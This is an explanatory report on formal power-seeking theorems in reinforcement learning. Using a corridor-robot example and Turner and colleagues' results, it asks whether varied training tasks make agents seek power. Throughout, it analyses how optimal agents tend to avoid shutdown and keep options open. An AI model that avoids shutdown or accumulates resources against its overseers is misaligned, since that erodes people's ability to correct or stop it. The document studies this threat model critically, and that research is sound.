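# Power-seeking theorems and training task distributions: does variety in training tasks make agents seek power?

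## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Power-seeking theorems are results in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most of them build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an agent's power in a situation as the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions (ways of scoring what happens). It then shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Avoiding shutdown is the standard example, since a switched-off agent can achieve very little under almost any reward function.

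Modern agents train on many tasks, each with its own reward function. An agent built on a language model might repair software in one training episode and search a database in the next. Training therefore also involves an average over reward functions, and the argument that variety leads to power-seeking treats this average as the one that defines power. If power is average success across reward functions, and varied training raises that average, then varied training should yield agents that gather general-purpose means (money, access, computing resources, continued operation) whatever their task.

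If that were right, making agents more general would by itself make them more inclined to seek power. This could happen without any developer writing a bad reward function, and inspecting the tasks one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cause would be the breadth of the collection. Breadth is also a large part of what makes an agent useful. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) come close to this worry in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, where they write that people could direct a useful general agent to a range of tasks, and that this flexibility can cause power-seeking tendencies. However, they are discussing the goals someone could give a decision procedure, not the tasks an agent has trained on.

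*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a version of the claim that is closer to training practice. It assumes that agents tend to learn whatever goals correlate most consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until this becomes a goal in its own right. But the paper also says that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations. It cites an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. Training with keys sometimes scarce and sometimes plentiful would presumably have weakened that habit. On this account, variety removes correlations that hold in only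 some tasks and leaves those that hold in nearly all of them. Whether resource acquisition correlates with reward that widely depends on the particular tasks, and no theorem establishes that it does.

### A fork in a corridor

The theorems use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the version Turner and colleagues use, the sets are finite and the agent always observes its current state.

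Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a storeroom, and the right branch leads to a hall with two more doors, one to a workshop and one to a laboratory. Every door locks behind the robot, and once it enters one of the three rooms it stays there. This world has five states: the fork, the hall and the three rooms. The robot has a choice only at the fork and in the hall.

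A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. With two choices at the fork and two in the hall, the robot has four policies, although the two that turn left differ only in what the robot would do in a hall it never reaches. A reward function gives each state a number, and here each reward function represents one task. The storeroom task gives 1 for every step the robot spends in the storeroom and 0 for every step elsewhere, and the workshop and laboratory tasks follow the same pattern. Turner and colleagues separate the environment from the reward, which in this example means keeping the building fixed and varying only the numbers attached to its rooms.

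Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives after one step and 0.81 if it arrives after two. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more expected discounted reward, and the amount that it earns from a given state is the optimal value of that state. For the storeroom task, the optimal value at the fork is

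0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

For the workshop task it is only 8.1, because the robot must first cross the hall and so collects its first reward a step later.

The discount factor can also change which way the robot should turn. Suppose the reward is 1 in the storeroom and 1.05 in the workshop. At γ = 0.9, the left turn is worth 9 and the right turn about 8.5, so the optimal policy goes left. At γ = 0.99, the left turn is worth 99 and the right turn about 102.9, so the optimal policy goes right. A far-sighted agent will accept a short delay to end up somewhere slightly better. More distant options matter more to such an agent, which is why many statements about power-seeking concern values of γ near 1.

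Now suppose a developer wants one policy for all three deliveries. The policy receives a description of the task along with the state. In each round, the training program draws a task, runs the robot, adds up the reward and adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, this tends to raise the policy's average reward, with each task weighted by how often the program draws it. Those frequencies are the training task distribution. Ngo and colleagues assume a much larger version of this setup, in which a single network first learns to predict large amounts of data and then learns by reinforcement to perform a wide range of computer-based tasks, with rewards that come mostly from a model of human judgements.

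### Many goals, the same means

Two of the robot's three tasks require a right turn. The robot earns no reward for being in the hall in any of them, so the hall is valuable only for the rooms it leads to, and it leads to more rooms than the left-hand door does. This example illustrates the informal idea behind the theorems, that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps.

The usual sources for this idea are Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro treated self-protection as a drive in goal-directed systems, Bostrom classed self-preservation as a "convergent" instrumental value, and both treated acquiring resources as central, as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) recounts. Bostrom's general statement, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some intermediate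 aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Stuart Russell's much-quoted example is that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits that thesis into two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents will actually pursue those means. To show that the second doesn't follow from the first, he notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A tendency to pursue some power is also different from a tendency to pursue it even when the result would be catastrophic for others. He thinks arguments about existential risk need this last and strongest claim, and he finds that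 neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea and tries to state precisely what is true in it, but it also concludes that such results are more likely to predict what artificial agents do if those agents will have opportunities for absolute or near-absolute power.

An optimal policy pursues useful means by definition. The reward function already includes everything that counts, so if robbing the bank is bad enough, the penalty outweighs the gain and an optimal policy avoids it. If a means still raises total reward after all such drawbacks are counted, an optimal policy uses it or something at least as good. This makes optimal policies convenient for proving theorems, but it also means the theorems assume that agents pursue what is useful. Thorstad disputes that step for real agents, and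 it needs a separate argument for trained agents.

### The formal papers

By 2019 AI researchers were publicly disputing the idea, and some thought it projected human motives onto machines. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had treated it formally in 2016, but Thorstad notes that most later theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2019 and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. In their model, the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't depend on anything like a human drive. If one action opens up a copy of the options another action offers, plus others, most reward functions favour the first.

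Three further papers each alter one part of that picture.

- Turner and Tadepalli (June 2022) drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and put in its place the weaker condition that its choices be retargetable, which means that permuting the input to the decision procedure, for example the reward function, can move the choice from one set of outcomes to another.
- Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that learns its true reward function only at some later step, and show that until then its best course trades expected reward against the ability to serve a range of possible tasks.
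- Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, turn from all conceivable reward functions to those under which an agent's behaviour on its training data is optimal, and argue that a goal drawn at random from this set is still likely to favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation.

None of the four proves that more varied training makes an agent seek more power. Reaching that conclusion from them requires settling what the average in the theorems refers to, what the agent knows when it acts, and how closely a trained policy resembles an optimal one.

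The theorems contain a probability distribution over reward functions, written D, which Turner and colleagues introduce as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". An observer's uncertainty about one agent's goal is different from how often each task appears in training, even where the same mathematics describes both. A related difficulty is that "most" in the theorems refers to a count of rearranged reward functions or distributions. In the corridor, the right turn is optimal for two of the three tasks, but if the training program draws the storeroom task nine times in ten, the right turn is optimal in only a tenth of the episodes.

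The disclosure time is the step at which the agent learns which task it has, and it can affect what the agent does even when the mixture of tasks stays the same. A robot that knows its destination before it reaches the fork can take the shortest way there, so it goes left whenever the parcel is for the storeroom. A robot that finds out only after it has passed the fork has to turn one way or the other without knowing, which gives it a reason to choose the hall, with its two doors.

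Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they leave extending their results to learned policies for future work. Krakovna and Kramar give two reasons why a result about most reward functions does not immediately carry over to a trained agent. The agent may never learn to optimise its training reward, and training shapes the goals it does learn, so those goals are not a random sample of all possible goals. Turner and Tadepalli raise a more basic doubt in a footnote, citing the view that reward modifies a network during training, and so affects how it generalises, but does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on.

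## Power as average optimal value, and what variation among tasks adds

Turner and colleagues base their measure on what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The average optimal value of a state s, taken over a distribution D of reward functions, is

V*_D(s, γ) = E[ V*_R(s, γ) ],

where R is a reward function from D and E denotes the average weighted by probability. Because it uses optimal values, the definition assumes an agent that plays perfectly (the same paper has a variant for agents that don't).

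Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of control over the future. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already stands, which the agent can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent adds up more and more future steps at nearly full weight. The formal measure, POWER, corrects both:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

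Subtracting R(s) removes the current step's reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent collects from the next step onward. It is on the same scale as the reward for a single step and stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In the delivery robot example, with γ = 0.9 and the three delivery tasks equally likely, the optimal values at the fork are 9, 8.1 and 8.1, which include no reward for the fork itself. Multiplying them by (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or one ninth, gives 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average, about 0.93, is the POWER of the fork. From the hall, the robot can complete the workshop and laboratory tasks, which contribute 1 each, but it can't return to the storeroom, so the hall has POWER 2/3. From the storeroom, it can complete only one of the three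 tasks, so the storeroom has POWER 1/3.

One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. With this mixture of tasks, turning right at the fork seeks more POWER than turning left.

### What each further option adds

In their worked examples, Turner and colleagues use a distribution that looks less like a list of tasks. Each state gets an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2. If the agent can also move to a second state, which it can never leave, it knows both rewards and picks the better one. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER rises to 2/3. Neither number depends on γ.

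A second option adds less to a far-sighted agent's POWER if the agent can't stay there. In another state in the same example, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbour from which it must come straight back. When the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step. The starting state's POWER is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

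*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), proves a result for any number of options. If an agent can choose among n states in one step and then stay in the one it chose, its POWER is the expected largest of n reward draws. With uniform rewards, the chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected largest draw is n/(n + 1). The nth option therefore adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to POWER.

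| Lasting options | POWER | Added by the last option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1/110 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1/10,100 |

Most of the gain comes from having any choice at all. On these numbers, an agent loses a great deal by entering a dead end and gains very little by adding an eleventh option to ten. That fits avoiding shutdown better than it fits accumulating resources without end. But how fast the gain shrinks depends on the distribution. The tenth option adds about an eighteenth of what the second added if rewards are uniform, and about a tenth if they are normally distributed and so have no upper limit.

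Options also differ in value. In one example in Turner's thesis, the agent can reach three states. Two have uniformly distributed rewards, and the third has a reward distributed like the larger of two uniform draws. POWER is 4/5, the same as for four options with uniform rewards. Distance lowers an option's value. At γ = 0.9, a state with POWER 2/3 is worth only 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65 to an agent that must first pass through one state where it has no choice.

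With independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is never less than the average reward of a single state. For continuous rewards and γ strictly between 0 and 1, it equals that average only where the agent's actions cannot affect which states it visits. POWER is at most the expected largest reward among all states, and a state reaches this maximum only if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay in the state it chose. In a world of five states with rewards uniform between 0 and 1, POWER therefore lies between 1/2 and 5/6.

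Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure of control, is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a fixed number of steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in that many steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and that two states can have equal empowerment even though one gives the agent more control over its path.

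### POWER on a grid

Gridworlds, which are maps of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays put, show the effect of the discount factor. One can estimate POWER at each cell by drawing many reward functions at random, computing the cell's optimal value for each and averaging the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sampling bound in Turner's thesis shows that about 18,500 draws are enough to estimate POWER at one cell to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

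Suppose the map is a three-by-three grid whose cells have independent uniform rewards. For an extremely short-sighted agent, only the next step counts, so POWER depends on how many cells it could occupy next. It can occupy three from a corner, four from the middle of a side and five from the centre, so its POWER in those positions is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

In a maze with the same kind of rewards and γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower along corridors and lowest at blind ends, and it differs little between cells of the same kind. (A blind end is not a dead end in the earlier sense, since the agent can walk back out.) At γ = 0.99, POWER peaks at a few cells near the centre of the maze. This is because the best cell may be ten or more steps from a junction near the edge, but no cell is more than seven steps from the centre. The same shift occurs on an irregular map of 220 cells, from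 many local peaks at γ = 0.1 to a few central ones at γ = 0.99.

Heat maps of POWER show which cells have more of it but not how much more, so the differences behind those central peaks may be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. Turner shows that in the limit γ = 1, all states have equal POWER if the agent can get from any state to any other. On the nine-cell map, every cell's POWER is then 9/10.

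So a far-sighted agent loses almost nothing by being in the wrong place, as long as it can walk back. It loses POWER by taking a step it can't undo, such as going through a door that locks behind it. With independent rewards, a deterministic environment and γ = 1, moving to a new state lowers POWER exactly when the agent can no longer reach some long-run outcome that would have been best for some reward function.

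### The value of knowing the task

In every calculation so far, the agent sees the reward function before it chooses a policy. Comparing this agent with one that must use a single policy for the whole mixture shows how much seeing the reward function first contributes.

For any fixed policy, value is linear in the reward function. If you average two reward functions state by state, the policy's value on the result is the average of its two values. Optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, one for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex: its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Writing R̄ for the average reward function and V^π for the value of a policy π, we get

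E[ max_π V^π_R(s) ] ≥ max_π E[ V^π_R(s) ] = max_π V^π_R̄(s).

The agent on the left learns R and then picks the best policy for it, while the agent on the right picks one policy and applies it to every task. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows its task could ignore that knowledge and use the single policy. The difference is the value of knowing the task before acting. It is zero if one policy is optimal for every task in the mixture, and positive otherwise.

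For the robot at the fork, with three equally likely tasks, the left side (rescaled in the same way as POWER) is 0.93. A robot that never learns its task delivers correctly one time in three whichever room it picks. It averages 0.33 if it picks the storeroom and 0.30 if it picks the workshop or the laboratory, since it arrives there a step later. Knowing the task is therefore worth 0.6, nearly two thirds of the total.

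The uninformed robot also does better by turning left, although the hall has twice the POWER of the storeroom. The hall's second door helps only a robot that will know which door it needs. POWER assumes the robot will have that knowledge, so the hall's high POWER gives an uninformed robot no reason to go there.

Turner proves a worst-case counterpart. Suppose a set of tasks contains a reward function and its reverse, which gives low rewards to the states that had high ones. Then any policy that can't vary with the task loses, on at least one of the two, at least half the difference between the best and worst attainable results. This kind of variety makes it valuable to know the task, but it doesn't by itself determine which states an uninformed agent should go to.

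### Disagreement and spread

The "variance" of a set of training tasks can mean that rewards differ in size from task to task, or that different tasks have different best outcomes. Only differences in the best outcome create option value, as a small calculation done for this report shows.

Suppose an agent will choose between two lasting options once it knows its task. Across tasks, the reward of each option follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the two rewards have correlation ρ. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The difference between the rewards is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the expected size of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Putting these together,

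expected maximum = μ + σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

(The definition of POWER asks for bounded rewards, to guarantee that the average exists. Normal rewards have no bounds, but the average exists here all the same.)

The choice is worth 0.56σ when ρ = 0, 0.18σ when ρ = 0.9, and nothing when ρ = 1. Correlation would be perfect if rewards varied between deliveries but never depended on the room. A second door would then be of no use to the robot, however much the rewards varied. When ρ = −1, so that whatever makes one room better makes the other worse, the choice is worth 0.80σ.

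The formula also contains σ, so where tasks disagree, a wider spread does increase the premium. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number also multiplies σ, and Turner proves that this multiplies POWER in every state by that number without changing the optimal policies.

This calculation gave both options the same mean reward. If the tasks favour one option on average, keeping the other available adds less. For example, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the stronger option's mean is 1.41σ higher (one standard deviation of the difference between the options), keeping the weaker option available adds only about 0.12σ to the mean reward from the stronger one alone. A large collection of tasks can therefore vary in wording, difficulty and reward and still give an agent little reason to keep its options open, if the same outcome is best for nearly all of them.

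### Changing the mix of tasks

How does POWER change when a developer adds tasks? Turner shows that it is linear in mixtures. If a share θ of the tasks comes from D₁ and the rest from D₂, the POWER of every state is

θ × POWER under D₁ + (1 − θ) × POWER under D₂.

Adding a group of tasks moves each state's POWER towards what it would be under that group alone, which can be higher or lower. POWER has no extra term for diversity. If the robot only ever delivers to the storeroom, the fork has POWER 1. Adding the other two tasks, at equal frequencies, lowers it to 0.93.

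The value of knowing the task rises with variety, from 0 to 0.6 in the same comparison. The convexity argument explains why. When a developer merges two groups of tasks, an informed agent's average result is the weighted average of its results on the two groups. An uninformed agent that could previously use a different policy for each group must now use one for both. The value of knowing the task is therefore at least the weighted average of its values in the separate groups, and it exceeds that average unless one policy is optimal for both groups' average reward functions.

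The ranking of states can also reverse. If the storeroom task makes up nine tenths of the mixture, the storeroom has POWER 0.9 and the hall 0.1. By the formal definition, the robot then seeks power by walking into a room it can never leave. Turner and colleagues give an extreme case in which the distribution rewards only the dead end, which then has maximal POWER. This conflicts with the everyday idea of power, but it follows from measuring power as success at the goals in D. A claim that a state has high POWER is therefore incomplete without the distribution.

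If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing 5% of the tasks in the mixture changes the POWER of any state by at most 0.05, according to another bound in Turner's thesis. Two states whose POWER differs by more than 0.1 will therefore keep their order. Small changes to the rewards themselves also change POWER only slightly, but they can change optimal behaviour completely. For example, if an agent gets a tiny reward for staying where it is and nothing for moving to a neighbouring state, staying is optimal. Moving that reward to the neighbouring state makes leaving optimal, even though the POWER of both states hardly changes.

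POWER is also a mean, so tasks with larger rewards affect it more. Suppose all three deliveries are again equally frequent, but the storeroom delivery pays 10 per step and the others still pay 1. The storeroom's POWER is then 3.3 and the hall's is still 0.67, so the left turn is more POWER-seeking, although the right turn remains optimal for two of the three tasks.

Turner and colleagues construct an example with independent uniform rewards in which the two measures also rank actions differently. At γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. High average success from a state does not guarantee a high chance that going there is optimal, so a theorem about one needs further conditions to imply anything about the other. Neither property, measured under a single distribution, can show that dead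 ends generally offer less power than crossroads. To support that claim, Turner, Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli compare each distribution with the versions of it that result from permuting the states.

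## What the theorems prove about optimal policies

Permuted distributions are compared by counting, as a choice among three fruits shows. Suppose an agent can take a cherry from one plate, or go to a second plate and take either an apple or a banana. It gives each fruit a utility and picks the fruit with the highest. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the fruits. The cherry gets the 3 in two of the six, and the apple or the banana gets it in the other four, so the second plate is the better choice in two thirds of the assignments.

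For any other three numbers, the fraction is at least as high. If a utility function makes the cherry strictly best, swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple makes the apple strictly best, and swapping the utilities of the cherry and the banana makes the banana strictly best. So each function that favours the cherry has two partners that favour the second plate. No two functions that favour the cherry share a partner, because repeating a swap restores the original function. With n fruits on the second plate, each of these functions would have n partners, and the fraction would be at least n/(n + 1).

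This argument makes no assumption about which utilities are likely. It starts from any three numbers and counts the ways to rearrange them.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting its rewards among the states. In the corridor, the storeroom task gives 1 to the storeroom and 0 to the other four states, so its orbit has five members, one for each state that could have the 1. A reward function that gives each of the five states a different reward has an orbit with 120 members.

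A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, the set of distributions produced by permuting the states in the same way. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has one member.

Turner and colleagues compare the definition of "most" to a vote among the members of an orbit. A quantity f₁ is at least as large as f₂ "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. Members with f₁ = f₂ don't count for either side. Therefore, f₁ ≥ f₂ for at least half the members of every orbit.

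This is weaker than the everyday word, since a drawn vote is enough. It is also stronger, because the condition has to hold in every orbit, whatever reward function or distribution one starts from. For independent, identically distributed rewards, the single member of the orbit has to satisfy f₁ ≥ f₂, so the result holds outright. (Giving each member one vote is a choice, and Turner and colleagues note that some members may be likelier than others in practice.)

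Such results also can't be combined into a longer ranking. Suppose that for most distributions the right-hand room has more POWER than the left-hand room, and that for most distributions the left-hand room has more POWER than being shut down. The two majorities may not consist of the same distributions, so it doesn't follow that the three fall in that order for most distributions.

### How a copy wins the vote

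Turner and colleagues describe each policy, or course of action over many steps, by its visit distribution. This lists how often the agent will visit each state, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. If a robot turns left at the fork, enters the storeroom and stays there, it makes one visit to the fork and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits to the storeroom. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value, so two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every reward function.

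One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in the second set into one in the first. The original corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the storeroom is one step from the fork and the workshop is two steps away. Suppose the building has an anteroom on the left, with a single door to the storeroom. A robot that turns left now passes through the anteroom and stays in the storeroom, and a robot that turns right passes through the hall and stays in the workshop or the laboratory. Swapping the anteroom with the hall, and the storeroom with the workshop, turns the left-hand route into one of the right-hand routes.

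If a reward function makes turning left strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the swapped states makes the route to the workshop worth what the route to the storeroom was worth, and vice versa. Turning right is then strictly better, because having the laboratory as an alternative can't make it worse. Repeating the exchange undoes it, so two different reward functions that favour left can't turn into the same one that favours right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as ones that favour left. In the orbit of the storeroom task, for example, the robot should turn right if the 1 is in the hall, the workshop or the laboratory, and left if it is in the anteroom or the storeroom. If the 1 is at the fork, both turns are equally good.

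Proposition 6.6 applies this reasoning to POWER. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. The copy can leave out options that are never uniquely best. The hall therefore has at least as much POWER as the anteroom for most distributions. The reverse is false, because the hall also offers the laboratory, which is uniquely best for some reward functions.

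Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state, where the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b. It has two parts with different conditions:

- If the agent can't return to the starting state after taking b, then a seeks at least as much POWER as b for most distributions.
- If a and b (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways from that state into the states they lead to, then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal for most distributions.

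Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, which suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

### When the copy is missing

Without the anteroom, the copy disappears, and the conclusion about optimal actions can fail with it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the five states of the original corridor have the rewards −20, 0, 1, 1 and 1 in some order. This orbit has 20 members. Turning right is better when

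0.1 × (reward in the hall) + 0.9 × (the better of the workshop and the laboratory)

is greater than the reward in the storeroom. Sorting the 20 members by where the −20 falls gives these counts:

| State with reward −20 | Right is better | Left is better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Workshop | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Laboratory | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 2 |
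| All | 7 | 9 | 4 |

The left turn wins by nine votes to seven, although the right turn leads to twice as many rooms. The robot must pass through the hall to reach either room on the right, and when the hall's reward is low enough, a single step there outweighs any reward in the rooms. For any γ below 1, replacing the −20 with a sufficiently negative reward gives the same count. "More options" in the propositions must therefore mean that one set of options contains an exact copy of the other, including the delays and the states along the way.

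### Where average-reward policies end up

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these two propositions need symmetries that are hard to satisfy. Their other main results avoid the problem of delay by setting γ = 1, where an optimal policy maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Rewards the robot collects on the way then make no difference, because the average depends only on how the robot divides its time among states in the long run. In the corridor, that means which room it stays in.

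Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. Suppose the first set contains a copy of the second, and no outcome outside the two sets (apart from those that are never uniquely best) shares a state with any outcome inside them. Then, for most distributions, the first set is at least as likely as the second to contain an outcome with the highest average reward. In the original corridor, the workshop and the laboratory form the first set and the storeroom forms the second. With the rewards from the table, turning right is now better for eight members of the orbit and worse for two. The other ten are ties, because the robot can earn an average of 1 on either side.

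Corollary 6.14 covers cases where an agent can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it can stay forever. For any one of these states, under most distributions, it is at least as likely that some other outcome is optimal as that staying there is. If the agent can reach a third such state with certainty, the reverse statement is false.

The corollary is about where an agent stays, so the agent may still pass through a state it tends not to stay in. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle on that exact spot forever, but it may well cross it. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and from this Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

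The tendency can be much stronger than "at least half" suggests. Suppose an agent must end up in one of 1,000 rooms, one of which represents shutdown, and each room has a different reward. Shutdown is then optimal only when it has the highest reward, which happens in one out of every 1,000 arrangements of the rewards.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but allow any reward function over the game's states, not just the usual score. In their example, a player who goes left dies at once and enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. A player who goes another way can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Going left is therefore average-optimal for only a minority of the reward functions in a typical orbit, even though few of them resemble the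 real score.

Each "game over" state shows its own final configuration, so dying later is a different outcome from dying immediately. The outcomes that outnumber immediate death therefore include later deaths. The corollary shows that, for any given terminal state, average-optimal players tend not to finish there, but it doesn't show that they tend to stay alive forever. It supports a general tendency to avoid shutdown only if the model has few shutdown states compared with the other states where the agent could end up.

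The results at γ = 1 extend only partly to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. It is harder to establish because actions that tie at γ = 1 may not tie at a lower γ. In the corridor, the hall's reward is less than 1 in six of the ten ties, so the left turn becomes strictly better as soon as γ drops below 1.

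### One policy, one reward function

Each policy in these theorems is optimal for one reward function, which is fixed and known from the first step. The robot with the laboratory task turns right because the laboratory is on the right. The hall's second door has no value to it, so it would turn right even if the workshop didn't exist. The robot with the storeroom task turns left and gives up two rooms that it has no use for. The tendency to turn right appears only when we count how many of these policies do so.

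None of these agents is uncertain about its task. The distribution D can describe an observer's uncertainty about the reward function, but Turner and colleagues point out that their results don't require such uncertainty, because they also hold when D puts all its probability on a single reward function. In that case, the claim is about the permuted versions of that function.

The agents in the theorems also don't maximise POWER, which doesn't appear in their reward functions. An observer calculates POWER from the environment and the distribution over reward functions, and in some environments seeking it is suboptimal for most reward functions. Thorstad makes a related point with an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to every other state. This agent shuts itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though many permutations of those values would favour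 staying on.

Turner initially overstated the connection between POWER and optimal behaviour. The first version of the work, in 2019, split a state's POWER into contributions from the courses of action that could be optimal. Its last theorem showed that if one set of courses contributed 2K times as much as another, it was at least K times as likely to be optimal. This was little use for predicting behaviour from POWER because, as Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out, calculating the contributions already requires knowing how likely each course is to be optimal. In December 2019, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* conceded that the result was "a bit tautological". None of the proofs was known to be wrong, and the post kept the claims that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and postpone the end of a game of noughts and crosses, but only in the limit of extreme far-sightedness.

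The 2021 version avoids this circularity by using the structure of the environment to prove the results about POWER and about optimal actions separately. Both results apply at γ = 1 when two actions from the same state lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set tends to seek more POWER and tends to be optimal.

### Which environments qualify

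*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, from July 2020, lists the assumptions behind the early results: infinitely far-sighted optimal policies, a finite and deterministic environment, and independent, identically distributed rewards with bounded, continuous distributions. The permutation argument later removed the restriction on rewards. The post also lists determinism among the assumptions already relaxed, and the 2021 theorems formally allow chance, but they have the severe requirement that a copy match probabilities exactly.

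Suppose the left-hand door leads to a faulty lift that takes the robot to the storeroom with probability 0.7 and to the basement with probability 0.3, and the right-hand door leads to a choice of 1,000 rooms. The robot can't leave any room it ends up in. No option on the right produces a 70:30 split between two rooms, so no swap of states creates a copy and theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. A direct count shows that its conclusion still holds. If all the rewards are different, turning right is best at γ = 1 whenever the best of the 1,002 rooms is on the right, so it is best in at least 1,000 of every 1,002 arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet, and they leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work. The example suggests that such an extension is plausible, but the published theorems don't include one.

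Reversible actions cause a different difficulty. Suppose none of the doors lock and the robot can wait wherever it likes. A robot that turns left can then come back and turn right, so both conditions in proposition 6.9 fail. At γ = 1 the extra steps don't lower the robot's average reward, so both turns are optimal for every reward function. Theorem 6.13 still applies to where the robot ends up, but it implies nothing about the first turn. Turner and colleagues draw the same distinction between destinations and actions. They think the forks their results need are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown is irreversible if nobody will switch the agent back on, but picking up a tool or opening a file can usually be undone.

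Loops can also stop theorem 6.13 from applying. If the robot in the unlocked building isn't allowed to wait at the fork, it can still walk back and forth between the fork and the storeroom. This is optimal when the fork has a reward of 1, the storeroom 0.5 and every other state 0, because it earns 0.75 per step on average. The loop shares the storeroom with the outcome of staying there, and the theorem requires that outcomes in the two sets it compares share no states with outcomes outside them. Corollary 6.14 has no such condition, so it still applies, but it only compares one resting place with all other outcomes taken together.

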